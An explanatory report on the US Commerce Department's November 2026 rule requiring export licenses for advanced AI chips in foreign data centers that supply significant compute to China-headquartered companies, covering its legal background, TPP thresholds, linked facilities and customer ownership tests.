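# The US license requirement for AI chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies (November 2026)

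## What the rule requires and why renting chips was legal before

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule amends the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. AI chips are processors built for the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A company can buy them or rent time on someone else's over the internet. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 its export rules did not stop a data center in a third country from renting them to a Chinese customer.

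The central requirement, in the new § 744.24 of the regulations, is that anyone who sends covered items abroad, or passes them on once they are there, needs a license if they know the items will go into a data center that provides significant compute to or for a restricted company. Covered items are advanced chips, the servers built around them, and related software and technology. A restricted company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Significant compute means more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement applies equally to data centers in Frankfurt and Kuala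 Lumpur. An operator that starts providing such a service after its chips have arrived needs a license at that point. Operators that were already providing the service before the rule was published have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a license, according to the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users of online shops and social networks.

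### The basics of US export control

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Lawyers often describe the items these regulations cover as "dual-use". The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) defines dual-use items as those with both commercial and military or proliferation applications, such as most computers, software and machine tools. It adds that the regulations also cover purely commercial goods.

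A license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a transaction that the regulations would otherwise forbid. Many exports don't need one. BIS requires whoever files the electronic declaration for a shipment to state whether the goods are leaving under a license, under a license exception (a standing permission that has its own conditions but requires no application), or as "no license required". A false statement in the declaration can itself be a violation.

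Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on what it contains. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips are classified under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations distinguish three kinds of transaction. *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". *Part 734* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. If a server goes from California to Singapore, then from Singapore to Malaysia, and then from its first Malaysian owner to a second, those steps are an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer, and each may need its own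 license. An owner who keeps the server but puts it to a different use also makes an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves. A shipment of chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is none of the three, and the new requirement applies only to data centers outside the United States.

BIS also sorts foreign countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela among them. China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is in other D groups but not in D:5, so BIS names it separately each time. The State Department decides which countries are under embargo, and its list governs where it differs from the BIS table. The class of restricted companies can therefore grow or shrink without a change to the chip rule.

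Some license requirements depend on the country an item goes to. The November rule includes one of these destination-based controls, under which a covered chip bound for any of five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, needs a license unless an exclusion applies, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Other requirements, which BIS calls end-user controls, depend on who receives the item. Section 744.24 is an end-use control, which depends on how the item will be used. The exporter has to find out whom the data center serves, because the shipping address and the buyer's name are not enough to determine whether the control applies. "Knowledge", the standard that triggers the duty, includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty.

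### Why renting fell outside the rules

A customer who rents computing power sends data to the chips over a network and gets results back, but does not receive the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) addressed this arrangement in an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a company's question about facts the company describes. In the opinion, dated January 13, 2009, the bureau concluded that the service of providing computational capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

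The company had asked five questions, and BIS's other answers were nearly as important. BIS said providers were not the exporters of data that customers produced on their machines. Providers also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the regulations did not cover the service. One license exception then barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using certain exported computers, even remotely. BIS said this ban did not apply to a cloud where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

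BIS attached limits to the opinion. Software or technical instructions that a provider sent to a customer could still be exports. An older provision forbids US persons from knowingly helping missile projects in certain countries, or chemical and biological weapons projects anywhere, and it covers services, so it applied to cloud providers. Treasury Department sanctions might require a separate license. The opinion also rested on the facts in the request, which described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", and nobody had asked BIS about a foreign company renting thousands of processors to train an AI model.

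A second opinion, dated January 11, 2011, dealt with cloud computing and "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law firm Nixon Peabody noted that year that the opinions covered only a limited range of scenarios and made cloud users, not providers, responsible for compliance.

The third opinion came on November 13, 2014. A company had asked about online stores in which customers use a program on the seller's server and never download it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and found no export of software, though it acknowledged that technology might be exported in such a setting. It even said that foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption software on a server in the United States without a license. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought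 the opinion completed BIS's explanation of how companies could sell cloud computing and storage across borders without needing a license.

These letters answered individual companies, and BIS could have reached a different conclusion on different facts, but it did not do so for advanced chips. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same hardware would have required a license. Chinese companies could therefore rent advanced chips abroad that they could not buy.

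Companies built businesses on renting out chips this way. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm now under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had been calling the practice a loophole for some time, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. When the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying it closed a loophole that China had been "exploiting for years".

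BIS closed the gap by regulating the chips, without declaring that renting them is an export. The new requirement applies when chips are shipped, or when their use changes because an operator turns installed chips over to a restricted company. Wiley Rein reads the rule as materially narrowing the position of the advisory opinions but not entirely upending it. The practical change for operators is still large. Under the 2009 opinion, providers did not need to ask about a customer's nationality, but BIS now expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. Whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate rentals in this way is disputed.

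### From the 2022 controls to the guidance of May 2026

The restrictions on buying chips came in stages, none of which covered renting them. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS has said that these controls, and the rules it added a year later to reinforce them, were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

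If a control applies only to certain destinations, a Chinese company can take delivery through a subsidiary somewhere else. BIS addressed this in rules it released on October 17, 2023. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to any restricted company, wherever it was located, so the requirement covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its parent in Shenzhen. It did not cover a data center under Singaporean or Malaysian ownership, even if it had Chinese customers, because the requirement depended on which company received the chips and not on who that company's customers were.

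The status of the 2023 requirement became unclear in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and moved the 2023 requirement for many of the items into it. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

BIS answered on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a license was still necessary for restricted companies outside the embargoed countries. It reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended it. The law firm Crowell & Moring gave the same account in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) and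 said the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS also said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. The guidance did not change the rules for a data center that rented to a restricted company but was not one itself.

In the meantime, the government had made some chips easier to buy. From January 15, 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviewed license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips and describes the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American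 third party and safeguards on remote access. Companies in China still could not buy the most advanced chips, so renting, which the November rule restricts, remained their only lawful way to use them.

### How and when BIS issued the rule

News reports and legal alerts give different dates for the rule because its release took several days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Sunday, November 15, 2026. The text became public on Monday, November 16, when BIS filed it for inspection. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and took effect on Thursday, November 19. The Associated Press had wrongly reported on Monday that the rule "took effect immediately". Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

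The document is an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once, and the agency collects public comments afterwards. US agencies ordinarily publish a proposal and take comments before adopting a binding text. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites the view of the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, that agencies often reserve the interim form for emergencies. It also reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to act without prior notice. But interim final rules are routine for chip controls. BIS used them in 2022 and 2023, and again to revise the 2023 rules. Companies must comply with the present text but have reason to expect amendments. Morrison Foerster urges industry to comment especially on the computing threshold and on how BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that work together.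 Comments go to regulations.gov under the number BIS-2026-0628. Companies that submit business secrets must mark them and begin the file name with "BC", or the comment becomes public.

The rule runs to 132 pages and has four parts:

- The first is the license requirement for data centers that serve restricted companies.
- The second is a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the sender files certain reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.
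- The third concerns the foundries that make chips to others' designs and the companies that package them. They must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls, and BIS has cut back the ways in which they can show otherwise.
- The fourth formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also warned foreign governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It said the possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system.

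### Aims, wording and authorship

The rule's stated aim is to keep restricted companies from using American chips to train and run advanced AI models that could support military and intelligence work. BIS gives as examples the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a company that needs a license to receive the chips should not be able to get the same computing power remotely without one. BIS exempts recommender systems because, in its view, they "do not pose the same national security threat". It writes that the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of restricted companies to train advanced models, not that they will prevent it. BIS has also promised to judge license applications case by case,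 so on paper the rule is not an outright ban.

The rule uses the abbreviation "SI", for "super intelligence", where other documents use "AI". Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The rule applies it to AI of any kind, although in writing about AI safety, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are therefore advanced AI chips, and the new term does not change what needs a license.

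According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy, both ordered the rule and wrote it. Agencies do not normally announce that others wrote their regulations, and Treasury's usual instrument in this area is financial sanctions, not export licensing. BIS did not explain the statement, but it came during an open dispute between Treasury and Commerce. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day of the release, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested, according to the Associated Press, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The press release is consistent with that dispute but does not establish who decided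 what. Legally, the rule belongs to Commerce, since BIS issued it under its own docket number and will rule on the license applications.

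## Which chips count and how much computing power triggers the rule

§ 744.24 can apply to a shipment only if the shipment contains covered items and the data center that receives them provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. An exporter can usually check the items against the control list with a data sheet. The total computing power is harder to work out, because BIS adds up chips across a whole site and sometimes across several, and published descriptions of the rule leave some doubt about which chips count.

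### The covered items

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers items in ECCNs 3A090 (except the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c) and 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology, wherever they are located.

ECCN 3A090 covers the chips themselves, and the rest of the list builds on it. BIS classifies chips by their TPP and by their performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. (Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area.) The limits are:

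- 3A090.a: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b: a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 with a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

BIS (2023) introduced these limits in a rule released in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them among the amendments of November 2026. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting around a limit on large chips by combining many small ones. Nvidia's L4, a low-power card for data centers, has a TPP of about 1,940, but its silicon is so small that its density is about 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just outside both paragraphs. BIS later required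 licenses for H20 sales to China anyway, by writing to Nvidia.

Gaming chips can be covered too. If the maker does not design or market a chip for data centers, 3A090.b does not apply to it, and 3A090.a applies only if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card exceeds that threshold, with a TPP of about 5,285.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Memory does none of the arithmetic that TPP measures, and a shipment of memory stacks alone does not fall under § 744.24. This exclusion does not apply to a finished processor such as the H200, which has high-bandwidth memory inside its package, because BIS classifies the whole package by its processing function, under 3A090.a.

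ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain chips above the 3A090 limits, so a server full of H200s is covered just as the loose chips are. Many servers and network devices also encrypt data, so their makers classify them under the encryption entries of the control list, such as 5A002 or 5A992. If one of these products also reaches the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090, it goes into a paragraph ending in ".z", such as 5A002.z, and stays under the chip controls. An exporter who sees "5A992" on a supplier's paperwork therefore still has to check for the ".z", even though the code often means an ordinary mass-market product.

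The associated software and technology are mainly the programs and know-how for developing or producing the hardware. BIS (2025) identified them in the AI Diffusion Rule as the relevant parts of ECCNs 3D001, 3E001, 4D090 and 4E001. They do not include ordinary programs that a customer runs on rented chips.

### Chips made abroad and servers built abroad

Nvidia designs its chips largely in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a server assembler in Mexico and then to a data center in Malaysia may never enter the United States. It is still subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, § 734.9(h), which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

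As BIS worded the provision in January 2025, a foreign-made item has to meet both a product test and a destination test. It meets the product test if it is in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the .z paragraphs and is either the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, such as chip design software, or made in a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or has a major component that is. A single important machine can be a major component. Practically every advanced AI chip meets the product test, because advanced chip factories all use American design tools or equipment based on American technology.

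The destination test is easy to meet because it requires only knowledge that the item is going to "any location worldwide" or will become part of a larger product that is. BIS introduced this worldwide scope in the AI Diffusion Rule. It has now repealed most of that rule but kept the scope, a combination that Morrison Foerster calls a major development. Section 744.24 can require a license only for items that are subject to the EAR. If BIS had gone back to a list of destination countries, a chip going from Taiwan to a data center in Germany could have fallen outside the EAR, and therefore outside the new requirement.

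Neither test depends on the chip's brand. In May 2025 guidance, BIS said that Huawei's Ascend chips were likely to be the product of US software, technology or equipment. Operators of data centers outside China therefore cannot assume that Chinese-designed chips are exempt.

Exporters cannot rely on a low share of US content either. Under the ordinary *de minimis* allowance, a foreign-made product is outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. Morrison Foerster reads § 744.24 as a "see-through" provision, under which covered US-origin items remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign product. Suppose a German company builds a computing system in which US-origin AI chips account for 15 percent of the value, and sells it to a data center in Brazil. Under the ordinary allowance, the system could be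 outside the EAR. Under § 744.24, the company needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide significant compute to a restricted company. On the law firm's reading, knowledge of the prohibited use at any point in the supply chain rules out the *de minimis* allowance.

### How to calculate total processing performance

BIS defines the measure in the technical notes to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

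MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist mostly of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Data sheet speeds in TOPS or teraflops (trillions of operations per second) normally include this doubling already, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

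Nvidia lists the large-server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying that speed by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs at about half the speed, so the product is almost the same. The H200 has more and faster memory but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also 15,832.

Nvidia's data sheets often lead with a figure twice as high, 3,958 for the H100. That figure applies to calculations with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros. BIS uses the "dense" figure, which applies to calculations without skipping. An operator who mistakenly used the sparse figure would calculate a TPP of 31,664 per chip and conclude that 379 H100s exceed the threshold, when the correct number is 758.

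If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. This made little difference for the H100, but it matters for newer chips with special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which would give a TPP of 40,000. At 4 bits it performs about 15,000 trillion, so its TPP is 60,000, even if the customer never uses 4-bit arithmetic.

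BIS still used this definition in its January 2026 policy on license applications for chips bound for China. The policy limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,919 (Federal Register, 2026).

### How many chips exceed the threshold

At 15,832 each, 757 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over the threshold. The same calculation for other chips, from the makers' dense figures, gives these results:

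| Chip | Peak speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Most full servers or racks within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 servers of 8 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 757 | 94 servers of 8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | about 20,919 | 573 | 71 servers of 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 | 41 servers of 8 |
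| Nvidia GB200 (per processor) | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |
| Nvidia GB300 (per processor) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

The requirement applies only when the total TPP is more than 12,000,000, so exactly 300 GB200 processors or exactly 200 GB300 processors do not trigger it. However, customers usually rent whole racks. A GB200 rack has a TPP of 2,880,000, so five racks exceed the threshold. A GB300 rack has a TPP of 4,320,000, so three racks exceed it.

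Whether a rack of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips exceeds the threshold depends on which of the company's speed figures BIS would accept. In January 2026, Nvidia gave the chip's 4-bit speed as 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). The higher figure depends on a feature that compresses data as the chip works. Using the training figure, a Rubin processor has a TPP of 140,000 and a rack of 72 has 10,080,000, which is within the threshold, while the inference figure puts the same rack over it at 14,400,000. BIS's instruction to use dense values suggests the lower figure, but its instruction to use the highest speed the maker claims could support the higher one. An operator planning to rent a single Rubin rack to a Chinese company would first want Nvidia or BIS to confirm which figure applies.

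The threshold applies to the computing power a data center provides to a restricted company, not to the size of a shipment. If a data center already provides 800 H200s to a restricted company, an exporter who knows this and sends ten more chips there needs a license for the ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering items destined for use in a data center that will provide the access, so it is not limited to the chips the restricted company will use. The exporter would need the license even if the ten chips were for a German bank that rents space in the same facility.

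### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

AI researchers measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations, which can be calculated from TPP. At 16-bit precision, a common choice for training, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster is 40 percent of that peak, or 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

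With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilization, the total would double to about 4.7 × 10^24. The 16-bit total is lower for GB300s because much of their TPP comes from 4-bit circuits. Two hundred of them running at 16 bits would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of how it trained its V3 model. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, the final training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections between chips, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. That cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold. A cluster of 757 H800s would have stayed within the threshold and could have completed the same run in about 153 days, assuming that it worked as efficiently. The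 chip-hour total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, which would have taken additional computing power.

Larger models take far more computing power to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about nine times as many as a data center at the threshold can perform in 90 days. Developers rarely publish such numbers for their newest models, so any comparison with the leading models of 2026 is rough. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A data center at the threshold would need more than ten years to perform that many at 16 bits, and doing it in 90 days would take 43 times the computing power. But better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a model of given ability, so 2.3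 × 10^24 operations produce a more capable model in 2026 than they did in 2024.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model. Ninety-four such servers fit within the threshold, and they could run 94 copies of the model, each answering many users at once. The fixed threshold therefore limits restricted companies much less in running advanced models than in training them, although the rule is aimed at both.

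### Linked data centers

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which are facilities connected by a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot avoid the requirement by spreading chips over several linked facilities. A digital link is enough, so the facilities can be in different cities or countries.

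Suppose an operator has 500 H200s in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam, and rents all of them to one Chinese company. The chips in Johor have an aggregate TPP of 7,916,000 and those in Batam 6,332,800, so neither site exceeds the threshold alone. If the operator's software runs the two sites as one pool, sending jobs to whichever has free chips and keeping copies of the customer's data at both, the sites are linked and their combined TPP of 14,248,800 exceeds the threshold. An exporter who knows this needs a license to send more covered items to either site. If the operator runs the sites as separate services, with no shared workloads or data, each stays within the threshold.

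Many arrangements between these two cases are open to dispute. Almost every data center has an internet connection, and many operators use one login system and one bill for all their sites, but neither seems enough to make the sites a unified whole. An operator that keeps backup copies of Johor's data in Batam replicates data but does not necessarily balance workloads between the two. Morrison Foerster's summary joins the three functions with "and", which suggests that all of them must be present, but an operator should check the definition in the regulation before relying on this.

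A customer might also link chips itself. A Chinese company could rent 500 chips from one operator and 400 from an unrelated one, then use its own software to divide a training job between them. The operators do not balance workloads with each other, and they may not know that they share a customer. Training across distant sites is slower when the chips have to exchange results constantly, but many jobs divide more easily, such as generating training data or answering users' questions. If links created by a customer do not count, a company could easily stay below the threshold at each operator by renting from several. Counting those links would require an operator to know about its customer's other suppliers.

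Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add the sites together and whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

### What goes into the sum

An operator also has to know whose use of which chips to add up. Consider a data center with 2,000 H200s, which have an aggregate TPP of 31,664,000. Three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 of them, and customers from other countries use the remaining 1,100. The operator could arrive at three different numbers:

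- All the chips in the building come to 31,664,000 TPP, well over the threshold.
- The 900 chips that the Chinese companies rent come to 14,248,800 together, also over it.
- The 300 chips that each Chinese company rents come to 4,749,600, well within it.

Most of the available evidence suggests that the threshold counts the computing power supplied to restricted companies, not the data center's total. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to data centers that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to these companies, which describes what the companies receive. Morrison Foerster likewise says that the control applies when "access exceeds" the threshold. News coverage is less precise. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a license requirement for any data center that serves such companies, with a threshold of more than 12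 million, which could be read as the data center's total.

BIS has counted installed hardware in other rules. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters using one license exception had to report the aggregate TPP of all chips in a cluster "once the cluster is complete". Another exception allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient, equivalent to 1,699 H100s. In a condition for companies with a general authorization to build data centers abroad, BIS counted only chips that the company owned and that met or exceeded the limits of 3A090.a. But BIS wrote these provisions to limit how many chips a company or country could acquire, while § 744.24 is about what a data center provides to particular customers. "Aggregate TPP" therefore has no single meaning across BIS's rules, and the older provisions are weak evidence for counting chips that a restricted company cannot use.

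It is less clear whether to count the three Chinese companies together. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in its explanation of the new end-use control, refers to access for "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* also uses the singular, which fits a separate count for each customer. But the bureau writes of "companies" in its summary and where it explains what happens when a data center changes its use. Morrison Foerster also uses the plural, which fits a combined count.

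Counting each customer separately fits the rule's focus on advanced models more closely, because three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot train the model that one company could train with 900. But a combined count is harder to evade. If BIS counted each customer separately, a Chinese group could rent through several subsidiaries, and BIS would have to decide when to treat them as one. An operator that wants to be safe under either reading has to count all its restricted customers together, which in this example means applying for a license.

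Shared and part-time use raises a different problem because TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A company that rents 1,000 H200s every Sunday has access to 15,832,000 TPP that day, but only about 2,260,000 averaged over the week. The operator needs a license if BIS counts the peak, but not if it counts the average. The phrase "access exceeds" suggests the peak, as does the TPP formula, which doesn't include hours. But counting the peak would treat the Sunday customer more strictly than a customer that rents 700 H200s all week and can do almost five times as much computing.

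Cloud companies also divide chips among customers. Software can split an H100 into as many as seven parts, each for a different user, and many services assign chips only when a job arrives. If a customer has the right to use 800 chips but normally uses 200, the operator has to decide which number to count. For an exporter, the contract is probably the better evidence, because usage records do not exist yet at the time of shipment, when the exporter has to judge what the data center will provide.

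It is also uncertain whether chips below the 3A090 limits count toward the total. It would take 5,068 H20s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. If only the 3A090 limits determine which chips are covered, a data center with only H20s has none. A data center with 5,000 H20s and 50 H200s, all rented to a Chinese company, has 12,631,600 TPP if every chip counts and 791,600 TPP if only the H200s do.

In all these cases, the regulation's definitions take precedence over law-firm summaries. BIS could amend the definitions in response to the comments that Morrison Foerster has urged companies to submit. Until BIS amends or explains the rule, an operator whose total is below 12,000,000 under one method and above it under another can ask BIS for an advisory opinion about its own case, as cloud companies did in 2009 and 2014.

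## Who the customer is and what the computing is for

A data center with 10,000 H200s needs a license under § 744.24 if it rents 758 of them to a Chinese company, but not if it rents all of them to German banks for the banks' own work. An operator therefore has to trace each large customer to its headquarters and owners, and sometimes identify the customer's own customers. If the operator finds a restricted company, it also has to ask what the company will use the chips for, because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems.

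### Headquarters and ultimate parent

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where it is incorporated or the nationality of its shareholders. Many large Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, but Alibaba's managers run the business from Hangzhou. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it, but its headquarters is in Beijing.

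Because meeting either half of the test is enough, it can also cover the Chinese subsidiaries of Western companies. Suppose a German carmaker rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia. If the users are engineers in its Shanghai branch office, the customer is still a company headquartered in Germany. If they work for a separate Chinese subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai, the wording appears to cover that subsidiary even though its ultimate parent is German. A user's login location is therefore weak evidence, and the operator needs to know which legal entity is the customer.

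Chinese subsidiaries abroad are a simpler case. Lazada, an online retailer, passes the first half of the test because its headquarters is in Singapore, but it fails the second because Alibaba has controlled it since 2016. It is therefore a restricted company. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same reasoning to chip purchases in its guidance of May 31, 2026. Ownership chains are often longer than this one. A Singapore company may belong to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a Cayman company that is run from Shenzhen. An operator that checks only the first offshore owner will not find the Chinese headquarters.

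A minority Chinese shareholder does not by itself make a company restricted. Sea, which owns the shopping platform Shopee and has its headquarters in Singapore, has long had the Chinese company Tencent as a large shareholder. In 2022 Tencent cut its stake to 18.7 percent and its voting power to less than 10 percent, so on those figures it is an investor in Sea rather than its parent.

It is less certain whether a customer has a Chinese ultimate parent if a Chinese company holds 30 percent of it, nobody else holds more than 5 percent, and the Chinese company chooses the chief executive. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't give a percentage at which a shareholder becomes an ultimate parent. The part of the EAR on foreign boycotts presumes control when an owner has more than half of the votes, when it has at least 25 percent and nobody else has as much, or when it can appoint most of the board.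 BIS wrote that presumption for another purpose, so it doesn't settle the meaning of "ultimate parent", but a customer whose Chinese owner meets it has good reason to ask BIS before treating itself as unrestricted.

Operators have to check for more than the license test covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects them to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in D:5 countries or Macau. "Persons" includes individuals as well as companies, and there is no minimum share. For example, a company headquartered in Singapore might have a sole owner who is a private investor living in Shanghai. On a literal reading, the company is not restricted, because its own headquarters is in Singapore and an individual has no headquarters. The operator still has to identify the investor, and should then ask who really manages the company and for whom it will use the chips.

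### Access "to or for" a restricted company

The control applies when a data center provides "direct or indirect access" to significant compute "to or for" a restricted company. The simplest case is a company in Shenzhen that signs the contract and logs in to the machines itself. The word "for" extends the control to unrestricted customers working on behalf of a restricted company. If a Malaysian contractor rents 1,000 H200s, trains a model to a Shenzhen company's specifications and hands over the result, the computing is for the Shenzhen company even though it never uses the chips itself. A company with a minority Chinese shareholder may rent chips freely for its own business, but if it trains a model for the shareholder, the control depends on where the shareholder is headquartered.

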